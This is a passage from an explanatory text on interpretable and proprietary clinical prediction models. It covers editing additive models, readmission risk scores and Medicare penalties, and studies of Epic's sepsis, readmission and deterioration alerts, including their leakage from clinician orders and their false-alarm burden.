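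The blood-pressure edit builds into the model a judgement about how harmful different mistakes are, which would normally guide the choice of threshold. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that edits depend on such judgements. For prostate cancer screening, where they consider false positives much riskier than missed cases, they might edit in the opposite direction. But a score that errs towards caution for some patients and not others is harder to interpret as a probability, and a hospital that then sets a cautious threshold adjusts for the same risk twice.

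People also disagree about what needs editing. Wang and colleagues had seven data scientists try the tool on a loan model in which applicants with almost no debt looked less likely to repay. Five thought the pattern made sense, but two of them removed it anyway, one to get a steady curve and the other to avoid penalising people for having no debt. One participant worried that users could add whatever relationship they liked. Wang and colleagues accept that logs and undo buttons will not prevent careless or malicious edits, and call for guidelines and for research on auditing.

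### What an edit can leave behind

Deleting a term removes only that term's points. Suppose training gives −0.40 to asthma and −0.10 each to wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are common in people with asthma. After an editor sets the asthma term to zero, a patient with all three still scores 0.20 too low.

Removing asthma from the inputs and retraining could be worse, because the wheezing term might move to −0.25 to compensate and would then also lower the scores of people who wheeze for other reasons. Editing the asthma term after training, as Caruana advises, avoids this shift. GAM Changer lists the features on which the affected patients differ most from everyone else, which shows an editor which other terms to check.

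Pair terms create a similar problem, because the same GA2M can be written in many ways. Caruana's slides illustrate this with 10x, which equals both 5x + 5x and 100x − 90x. Similarly, the points for asthma could be in the asthma curve or in a term for asthma and age together, and an editor who cleared only the curve would miss any points in the pair term. Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021) address this in *NODE-GAM*, which builds GAMs and GA2Ms out of neural networks. They use a procedure called purification to move as much of each effect as possible from the pair terms into the single-feature curves.

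Even a purified curve describes only a correlation. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining the model would change some of the other curves. They say a detail such as the jump at 67 could come from chance, a correlated or interacting feature, something nobody recorded, or a real effect of retirement. The curve shows exactly how the model uses age, but not which of these explanations is right.

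### Different curves from the same records

Chang and colleagues showed that the choice of algorithm also matters. They compared EBMs with other ways of fitting a GAM, including splines, which draw smooth curves, and FLAM, which keeps a curve flat unless a jump clearly improves the fit. In data on defendants scored by COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, a version of the EBM that always chose the most useful feature next showed no effect of race. A spline model with about the same accuracy showed a strong effect.

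They suggest that an algorithm that relies on few features can move the effect of race into other features correlated with it. The same could happen with asthma. If an algorithm assigned the whole pattern to wheezing and chronic lung disease, a reviewer would see nothing to correct in the asthma curve.

To find out which curves to trust, Chang and colleagues kept the real patients' features but replaced the outcomes with artificial ones generated from known curves. They then measured how closely each algorithm recovered those curves. They did this with five sets of known curves and kept each algorithm's worst result, on a scale where 0 is the worst algorithm in a test and 100 the best. The results for the pneumonia patients were:

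| Algorithm | AUC with real outcomes | Worst-case recovery of known curves |
|---|---|---|
| FLAM | 0.853 | 64 |
| XGBoost limited to one question per tree | 0.850 | 60 |
| EBM | 0.853 | 40 |
| Splines | 0.852 | 4 |

The AUCs are practically the same, but the recovery scores range from 4 to 64. Choosing a GAM by its accuracy therefore does little to ensure that its curves are right, and anyone editing the model relies on those curves.

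The table also weakens an argument that Caruana and colleagues made in 2015. They had found that splines drew a smoother age curve and were only about as accurate as logistic regression, and they took this as a sign that the extra detail in their own curves was probably real. In the later comparison, splines came within 0.001 of the EBM on the same records, so the jumps at 67 and 86 can have added very little accuracy.

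Smooth curves can hide problems in the data and distort risk estimates. In intensive-care records from the MIMIC-II database, the EBM and FLAM curves for a measure of lung function dropped sharply at 332. This was the average value, which someone had filled in wherever the measurement was missing, mostly for healthier patients. The sharp drop made the problem easy to spot. Splines could not fit the drop, so they bent the curve between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk for patients who really had values in that range.

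### Jumps where doctors start treatment

In the same intensive-care records, the EBM's risk curve for systolic blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors step up treatment at these levels. Suppose the risk of death without treatment is 8.0% at a pressure of 174 and 8.2% at 176, and doctors start a drug at 175 that prevents a quarter of deaths. The recorded risk at 176 will then be about 6.2%, and a model trained on the records will predict a lower risk for the patient at 176 than for the healthier patient at 174.

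Lengerich and colleagues, who found the same kind of reversal in their work on creatinine, looked for such patterns systematically in 2025, using simulations, real patient records and data spanning long periods. They report that treatment thresholds at round numbers produce sudden jumps in mortality risk and reversals in which sicker patients die less often. The patterns have persisted despite advances in medicine.

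A model used to decide whom to treat needs these dips removed, for the same reason it needs the asthma term corrected. But a hospital reviewing its own practice might want to keep them, because they may point to patients just below a threshold who are not getting a treatment that works.

A dip in a curve still does not prove that a threshold exists. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the EBM and XGBoost curves showed an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175. A hospital that suspects a threshold can check in its treatment records whether patients just above 175 received more treatment than patients just below.

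## Predicting 30-day hospital readmission

In a second case study in their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues used the same kind of model to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. This model had 4,456 terms, whereas the pneumonia model had 56, few enough for a doctor to look at every one.

### Why American hospitals predict readmission

Unplanned readmissions cost $44 billion a year in the United States, and about 27% of readmissions are preventable, according to estimates cited in *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical* (Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a readmission tool used at Duke's hospitals.

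Hospitals can also lose income over readmissions. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare (public insurance mainly for people over 65), has cut payments to hospitals with excess readmissions since October 2012. According to its *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, CMS counts unplanned returns after heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive lung disease, bypass surgery, and hip or knee replacement. The cut is at most 3%, but it applies to the base payment for every traditional Medicare admission, whatever the patient's condition.

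Most cuts are much smaller. The average penalty is about a third of one per cent, or some $330,000 for a hospital with $100 million in affected payments, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *CMS: More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026*. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*, reports that 2,334 hospitals, or 80%, are losing money to these penalties in the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

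Follow-up calls and visits take staff time, so hospitals want to know which patients to prioritise. Makam, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting 30-Day Pneumonia Readmissions Using Electronic Health Record Data*, give the usual reasoning: such programmes are thought to be most cost-effective when aimed at high-risk patients, "who are most likely to benefit". That wording equates high risk with likely benefit.

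### Did the penalties cost lives?

A hospital can reduce readmissions by caring for patients better after they leave, or by being slower to admit those who come back. *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) cites research by Wadhera and others suggesting that readmissions fell modestly after penalties for readmissions began, but that the penalties may have led to more deaths within 30 days. But Khera and colleagues (2018) found in Medicare records that deaths after discharge for heart failure and pneumonia were already rising before the penalties and did not rise faster afterwards. They disagree about what would have happened without the penalties, which is hard to establish because the penalties took effect across the country at once.

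The fall in readmissions may be partly an artefact of how hospitals record diagnoses. CMS adjusts readmission rates for how ill a hospital's patients are, so a hospital that records more diagnoses can appear to improve without preventing any readmissions.

This dispute is about a payment policy. Even if the penalties raised mortality, that would not mean any hospital's risk model was wrong, and a better model would not remove the incentive to turn people away.

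### What a readmission records

Readmission is a poor measure of illness, because a patient returns only if someone decides to admit them and they can get to a hospital in the first place. Makam and colleagues studied 1,463 pneumonia patients from six Texas hospitals, 13.6% of whom returned within 30 days. Their published counts show all three influences:

- **Illness and discharge decisions.** Of the patients who left with at least one unstable vital sign, such as a fast heart rate, 18% came back, compared with 12% of the others. Some of them might have stayed out of hospital if they had gone home a day later.
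- **Poverty.** The figure was 20% for people from areas with a median income below $30,000 and 13% for everyone else. Low area income still predicted readmission after adjustment for severity of illness.
- **Insurance.** About 18% of Medicare patients returned, but only 5% of those in a group made up of charity care, self-payment and other arrangements. Medicare patients are older, which probably explains part of the gap, but people facing the bill themselves may also stay away when they need care.

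Discharge to a hospice predicted fewer readmissions, although hospice patients are among the sickest. Deaths cause a similar problem in datasets that include patients who died within 30 days of discharge, because someone who dies at home on the third day counts as not readmitted. Makam and colleagues excluded these patients.

Since fiscal 2019, CMS has partly accounted for poverty by comparing each hospital with others that have a similar share of patients on both Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

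### A model with 4,456 terms

Caruana and colleagues trained their model on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 from 2013, all from a collaboration with one large hospital. Each patient had 3,956 features, including laboratory results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays. Of these patients, 8.91% returned within 30 days.

| Model | AUC on the 2013 patients |
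|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.767 |
| GAM | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.783 |
| LogitBoost | 0.784 |

The GA2M's lead over logistic regression was about twice as large as on the pneumonia data, and the model performed about as well as LogitBoost, which is too complex to interpret. The later year's data were also a harder test than the random split in the pneumonia study, though they do not show how well the model would perform at another hospital.

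Instead of presenting the whole model, the paper shows the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. The first patient had a predicted risk of 93%:

| Term | Points added |
|---|---|
| 40 inpatient visits ever | 0.314 |
| 19 inpatient visits in the last 12 months | 0.302 |
| 10 inpatient visits in the last 6 months | 0.278 |
| 4 inpatient visits in the last 3 months | 0.214 |
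| Large doses of amoxicillin, an antibiotic | 0.199 |
| Large doses of verapamil, for high blood pressure and angina | 0.187 |
| Total | 1.494 |

A doctor can make sense of this. The patient is in and out of hospital, and Caruana and colleagues infer from the patient's drugs an infection that may not be responding to treatment, and probably heart disease.

But the six terms explain less than a third of the score. The average risk of 8.91% corresponds to log-odds of −2.32. Adding the six terms' total of 1.49 gives −0.83, a risk of about 30%. A risk of 93% requires log-odds of +2.63, so the other 4,450 terms, which the reader never sees, add a net 3.46.

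The second patient's top six terms were all drugs used in or alongside cancer treatment. Caruana and colleagues take them as a sign of aggressive chemotherapy for a cancer that may not be responding. But the target was readmission for any cause, so some patients like this one may have been coming back for their next scheduled round, and their terms would look the same.

### Can anyone read it?

Caruana and colleagues say that the model's predictions can be fully "understood", both for single patients and for the model as a whole. The claim is reasonable for single patients, since they report that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant. It is much weaker for the whole model. Reviewing the graphs for all 4,456 terms at one minute each would take about 74 hours, and they concede that experts cannot carefully examine every term in a model this large.

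A reader can look up any term and change it, but reading a few patients' largest terms is a poor way to find the unsuspected patterns that worried the 1990s team.

The lists in the paper contain only terms that raise risk, so they would not show an error like the asthma term, which lowered it. Patients affected by such an error would have low scores, which staff have little reason to question. The paper's third patient had a predicted risk of 8.73%, just below average, even though her six listed terms added 0.20 points. Other terms must have subtracted about 0.22, but none of them is shown. A list that also ranked the terms lowering her risk, which the model can easily supply, would be a better check.

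The readmission model contains patterns that resemble the asthma one. People with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year have a lower predicted risk than people with a few. Many of them are dialysis patients, who have kidney failure but see medical staff once or twice a week. If a hospital cut back that care because of their low scores, it would repeat the asthma mistake.

Newborns also look low-risk. The age term is −0.04 for babies up to two months old, a larger effect than the +0.03 for people of 90 and over. Caruana and colleagues attribute this partly to the hospital not sending frail newborns home. The prediction is sound for babies whom doctors have already judged fit to leave, but it would be misleading as evidence for making that judgment.

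The newborn effect multiplies the odds of readmission by only 0.96, so it would not appear in any list of a patient's largest terms. Caruana and colleagues found it by examining the age curve and enlarging its first two years. To do this, they had to choose to look at age from among nearly 4,000 features.

A reviewer could rank the terms by the most they can add to or subtract from any patient's risk score, as the paper suggests, then start with those that lower it most and ask whether treatment explains them. This could still miss a pattern split among correlated features, as the first patient's admissions are split among four terms.

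Even a readable label can be misread. One of the third patient's terms is labelled "malignant adenomatous neoplasm", a cancer, but the paper's text describes it as a benign tumour.

### Epic's readmission model at other hospitals

Many hospitals use a readmission model from Epic, which supplies record systems to about 41% of the American inpatient market. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled five studies of the model, covering 145,595 patients. The average AUC was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.73). Epic had reported 0.73 (0.73 to 0.74) from one site, in documentation that requires institutional access.

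Patel and colleagues conclude that the model underperformed Epic's figures because the two intervals do not overlap. As printed, both include 0.73, so the evidence for a general shortfall is thinner than they suggest. The results for each group of patients are more useful:

| Patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| Three Duke hospitals, general inpatients | 0.72, 0.72 and 0.76 |
| Denver, general inpatients | 0.71 |
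| Lucerne, Switzerland, general inpatients | 0.69 |
| Pennsylvania, cancer patients | 0.69 |
| Duke, patients receiving antibiotics by injection or drip after discharge | 0.51 |

For general inpatients in the United States, the model did about as well as Epic said. In the last group, with only 467 patients, it did no better than guessing. A hospital could have learned this only by testing the model on those patients, since neither the advertised figure nor the pooled average shows it.

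### What happened when hospitals acted on the scores

Kaiser Permanente, which both insures and treats its members, introduced a follow-up scheme called the Transitions Program at 21 Californian hospitals in 2016 and 2017. The program predicted each patient's risk of readmission or death using a logistic regression with only five predictors: severity of illness, other diseases, length of stay, recent admissions, and whether the patient was to receive full resuscitation. Patients with a predicted risk of at least 25% got phone calls from a case manager and help arranging a doctor's appointment. Those at 45% or above were supposed to get more calls.

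Marafino and colleagues evaluated the programme using 1.5 million hospital stays. They compared the change in readmissions among patients above the 25% threshold with the change among those below it, and estimated that the programme cut readmissions by 2.5 percentage points, from about 27%. Comparing patients just above the threshold with those just below gave a similar estimate of 2.7 points. Overall mortality did not change. The study was not randomized, but the result is fairly convincing because two methods with different weaknesses agreed.

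Patients with a predicted risk above 45% seemed to benefit least. Their odds of readmission were 0.97 times what they would otherwise have been, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.06. That interval includes the overall effect of 0.91, so the difference could be due to chance. These patients also received hardly any of the extra attention planned for them, averaging 5.8 contacts compared with 5.6 for the medium-risk group.

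Randomized trials have been less encouraging. In *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk of Readmission* (2023), patients selected with a validated risk score received education before discharge and two phone calls afterwards. Readmissions did not fall, and slightly more patients died in the group that received the calls, a statistically significant difference. About 30% of that group were told to contact their doctor, which may have led to some admissions. In *Care Coordination for High-Need, High-Cost Commercially Insured Patients* (2025), a trial with 93,379 people, calls from nurses had no detectable effect on admissions, emergency visits or costs.

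### High risk and likely benefit

A risk score estimates what will happen to a patient under usual care, not how much a programme of phone calls would change that. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one patient whose risk the programme would cut from 60% to 50% and another whose risk it would cut from 30% to 10%. A hospital that ranks patients by risk would call those like the first, but calling 100 of them would prevent 10 readmissions, while calling 100 like the second would prevent 20.

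A more accurate or more readable model would not solve this. Anyone at Kaiser could read a five-predictor score, but they still could not tell from it which patients would respond to a call.

The 2020 study estimated benefit with a causal forest, which sorts patients into small groups with similar records and, within each group, compares readmissions among those who did and did not receive the programme. The estimated benefit was largest for patients with a risk of roughly 15% to 35%. The study calculated that Kaiser would prevent 2,478 readmissions instead of 1,246 if it enrolled the fifth of patients in each risk band with the largest estimated benefit. This would require about 40,000 enrolments a year, the same as before.

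That projection depends heavily on patients below the 25% threshold, who account for 63% of readmissions. The programme did not routinely enrol these patients, so their benefit had to be inferred from higher-risk patients who resembled them in other ways.

Kaiser later ran a randomized test, which Escobar, Flagg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning*. It included 9,959 patients with a risk below 25% whom a newer model had identified as likely to benefit. Of those assigned to the programme, 7.7% were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 8.2% under usual care. The difference was not statistically significant. If it was real, the programme prevented about one readmission for every 200 patients assigned, whereas the 2020 projection was one for every 16. Even the favourable end of the confidence interval,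 a 19% reduction, would mean one for every 64.

The trial is an inexact test of the projection because it left out higher-risk patients and case managers could override the assignments. It also compared the programme with usual care, so it cannot show whether ranking by benefit works better than ranking by risk.

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (2026) compares ranking people for outreach by predicted benefit with ranking them by predicted risk, among people insured by Medicaid. Ranking by benefit led to fewer acute care visits, although staff reached and engaged similar shares of both groups. People chosen by benefit tended to have a new diagnosis, a new medicine or a denied insurance claim, while those chosen by risk tended to have several chronic illnesses and frequent hospital stays. A care manager can plausibly do more for the first group, but the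 study was not randomized, so other differences between the groups may account for some of the result.

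## The Epic sepsis alert

A sepsis alert has to help within hours, whereas a readmission score can take a day to reach a case manager and still be useful. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) estimate that sepsis accounts for 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and cite evidence that mortality rises by 4% with each hour's delay in treatment. But the early signs are vague. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh explains that doctors can be sure of sepsis afterwards but often not while it is unfolding.

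Researchers had built many sepsis models, but few hospitals adopted them. Hospitals instead turned to models from the companies that sell record systems, because those companies could put a score directly into the patient's record. Epic trained its sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. It released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals went on to use it (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

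Version 1 was a penalized logistic regression, trained with a penalty on large weights to keep it from fitting chance patterns too closely. Every hospital used the same weights. The software produced a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

Anyone with the list of inputs and weights could have followed the model's arithmetic, but Epic owned the model and described its performance in a confidential information sheet. Singh complained in Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* that the developer alone decides what such a sheet reports. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic replied that customers had "complete transparency" into the model. Both statements may be true, since a company can show customers information that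 outside researchers cannot see.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Singh and others published a test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
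| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. Of the 6,971 flagged stays, 843 (12%) involved sepsis, which is about 8.3 flagged stays per true case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* gives 15, which does not fit these counts. If staff reassessed a patient at every high score, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would need 109 assessments to find one case.

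Most of the true alerts were for patients doctors were already treating. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics by three hours after the onset of sepsis, so the model flagged 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up. Of the 1,709 sepsis patients the model missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway and about 680 did not. The model therefore flagged about 21% of the sepsis patients whose treatment was late, hardly more than the 18% of patients it flagged overall.

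Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to screen widely. Such a team brings critical-care staff to patients who are getting worse on an ordinary ward. The company said that a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. It also said that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

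The point about thresholds addresses only part of the criticism. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then catch fewer than a third of the cases. The AUC would still be 0.63.

A review by Patel and colleagues lists widely varying AUCs, from 0.54 to 0.72, at nine other hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common. The pooled AUC was 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, well below Epic's range. The pool counts some Michigan patients twice, because two of its studies cover overlapping periods at the same hospital, but the other nine hospitals alone would support much the same conclusion.

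### When does sepsis begin?

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic counted a stay as sepsis if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which look for signs of inflammation and failing organs. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes are imprecise and that Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians".

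Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and others that used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. That study was at a different hospital, so the definition of sepsis may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model can predict well which patients will get a sepsis diagnosis without being much use to the person making it.

Epic later adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that combines suspected infection with a worsening organ-function score. A company spokesperson quoted in the AI Incident Database said this definition "didn't exist" when Epic developed the first model. The definition came out in 2016, which is consistent with the model's training data ending in 2015, but Epic released the model in 2018.

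### Inputs that record a doctor's suspicion

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, and often starts antibiotics before the result is back. Those orders go into the record that the model uses, and they predict sepsis very well because they reflect the doctor's suspicion.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 10 develop sepsis, and doctors order blood cultures for 9 of them and for 5 of the other 90. A model whose only input is "blood culture ordered" would flag 90% of the sepsis cases and leave 94% of the other patients unflagged. Its AUC, with ties counted as half, would be 0.92. Before the doctors order any cultures, however, every patient would have the same score and the AUC would be 0.5. The model would do well in a test on complete records but give doctors no new information.

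Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for this effect in version 1. They took 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and gave each the highest score the model had produced before a chosen cut-off time. They then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
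|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, so the last row applies to most cases. Before any of these orders, the model ranked patients no better than guessing, and a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any patient in the hospital.

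Some of that fall would be expected even without the influence of doctors' orders, because early in a stay the record contains less information and the illness itself may barely show. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The larger fall suggests that Epic's model did rely on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. But the comparison model's poor result suggests that removing those signs would not have produced a useful early warning.

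Version 1 included antibiotics among its inputs. Publishing the formula would have helped expose the problem, but a positive weight on antibiotics would not have looked wrong. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, whereas they would expect more sepsis among patients on antibiotics. A reader would have had to ask when each input enters the record, which a list of weights does not show. A published sentence explaining that Epic used clinicians' own actions to date the onset of sepsis would have been a clearer warning, and disclosure rules are meant to bring out this sort of fact.

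The Michigan researchers found the weakness from stored scores and the times of orders. The same test would have worked on a neural network.

### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, which is a set of many decision trees built in sequence. Unlike the trees in Caruana's additive models, these can combine many features, so nobody can plot the model as a set of curves. It uses 66 features, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

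Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each retrained it locally. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
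| Alerts to check per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 did better at every site and threshold. Its performance dropped only slightly, to AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the clinicians' first relevant order.

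So version 2, which is harder to read, ranks patients better. But Epic also changed the target, the inputs and the training, so the gain may not have required a harder-to-read model. The test also used the Sepsis-3 definition, which Epic had used to train version 2 but not version 1. A fair test of how much accuracy a readable model loses would train an additive model and a harder-to-read one on the same records with the same target, as Caruana and colleagues did for pneumonia. Neither Wong's team nor Dutta's made that comparison.

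Some of the AUCs also overstate the model's performance. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals around Boston and measured an AUC of 0.89. But 68% of those encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and such patients are easy to rank below people with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Emergency patients who were sent home may also have raised the AUCs at Emory and MetroHealth, where half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less.

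The alert's measured performance also depended on the definition of sepsis. In the same Boston data, the AUC was 0.94 with Medicare's definition and 0.85 with the CDC's. At a threshold that flagged 21% of encounters, 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition and 6% by the CDC's.

Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognized sepsis, which is true of scores from before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. But for scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues saw no such drop at their four sites, so hospitals may differ in how much version 2 depends on doctors' suspicions. Its inputs still include procedures and the medicines patients are given.

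Two limits affect everyone who uses the model. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching only about 42% of the total. The second limit is the definition of sepsis. Sepsis-3, as these researchers applied it, requires orders for a culture and for antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected counts as not having it. An alert that prompts those orders can also cause its own prediction to be counted as correct, and this problem carries over into any later retraining.

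### The burden of false alarms

Even at the best of the four sites, about three in four flagged patients never developed sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. In Dutta's data, the positive predictive value did not pass 50% at any threshold, even at scores that few patients reached.

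These figures count each patient once, but nurses deal with individual alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) measured performance by patient and by prediction for 31,951 stays at three hospitals, using version 2 without local training. At the patient level, the AUC was 0.86 and there were 6 false alerts for each true one. When hourly scores were judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

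The per-patient method compares a septic patient's highest score shortly before onset with a non-septic patient's highest score over the whole stay. Most patients without sepsis leave within hours, so they have little time to set off a false alarm. The method also ignores alerts that a septic patient set off too early to count. The hourly method also involves arbitrary choices, such as the eight-hour window, but it is closer to what staff experience.

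Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts. In their data, an eight-hour silence after each alert greatly reduced the number of alerts, although most of the remaining alerts were still false. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour silence, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53. They think patients who later develop sepsis often set off an alert too early, and the silence then blocks the one that would have come at the right time. A hospital that wants fewer interruptions may therefore do better to have a nurse screen the patients than to silence repeat alerts, though nobody in these studies compared the two.

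### Do the alerts help patients?

The evidence on version 1 is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Cull and others reported that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after their hospital introduced the alert.

Dutta and colleagues think Cull's result may be seriously biased, because it relied on billing codes and a sepsis campaign can lead staff to notice and record milder cases. If 20 of 100 recorded patients die, the death rate is 20%. Recording another 50 patients with milder cases, who would have survived anyway, lowers the rate to 13%, although the same 20 patients die.

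A randomized trial in MetroHealth's emergency department in Cleveland avoided this problem. When doctors and pharmacists could see Epic's warning, patients got antibiotics sooner and had more days alive and out of hospital than those who received usual care. This is the best evidence that the alert can help, but it comes from one emergency department where pharmacists also received the warnings, and it provides little evidence about patients already on a ward.

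The most prominent evidence that a sepsis alert lowers mortality concerns a different system, TREWS, from Johns Hopkins University. Scientific American covered two 2022 studies of it, which linked a prompt response to the alert with treatment nearly two hours earlier and sepsis mortality about 18% lower. The researchers compared patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours with those whose clinicians did not. They adjusted for differences in illness but did not assign the alerts at random. Clinicians may respond faster when sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and either could affect survival. The studies show that patients did better when staff responded quickly, but they do not establish that having the system improved the hospital's results.

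In July 2026, Thomas Nahass and colleagues published a larger result on another Epic product, the Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk that a patient will get seriously worse for any reason. Some readers may mistake this result for a success of the sepsis model. Patel and colleagues put the index's pooled AUC at 0.79, close to the 0.80 that Epic reports, so a secret model does not always fall short of its maker's claims.

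The Epic Deterioration Index (EDI) combines 31 variables and updates every 15 minutes. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes how a score above 60 sends a message to the phones of the hospital's rapid response team. The software does not send the message if the patient is already in intensive care, is receiving comfort care, or has set off a similar alert in the past six hours.

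RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the 11 New Jersey hospitals in the study, reports that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The study covered 23,132 such patients. The share of their stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower.

A comparison of patients before and after a rollout cannot prove that the notifications drove the reduction, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" it. The raw death rates correspond to a 24% fall in the odds of death, so part of that fall disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. Other differences may remain. The hospitals had also trained staff, added alerts to the record and raised awareness of deterioration. The study's senior author credited "the partnership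 around the algorithm" for the benefit.

A rough calculation supports that reading. Lowering the odds by 18% from a death rate of 23.1% gives about 19.8%, or 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients. The same 1,000 patients had 122 more stays with a rapid response call. If the extra calls were the only cause, about one in four would have had to save a life, which seems too many. Better care on the wards and earlier arrival at calls that would have happened anyway could each explain some of the difference.

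A one-hospital study of the same index, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), had a stronger design because it compared patients on either side of the threshold, as the Kaiser study of follow-up calls did. Among 9,938 patients, the alerts were associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. The study counted rapid response calls as a bad outcome, whereas the New Jersey hospitals set up their alerts to prompt more of these calls.

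## A care programme that used cost to stand for illness

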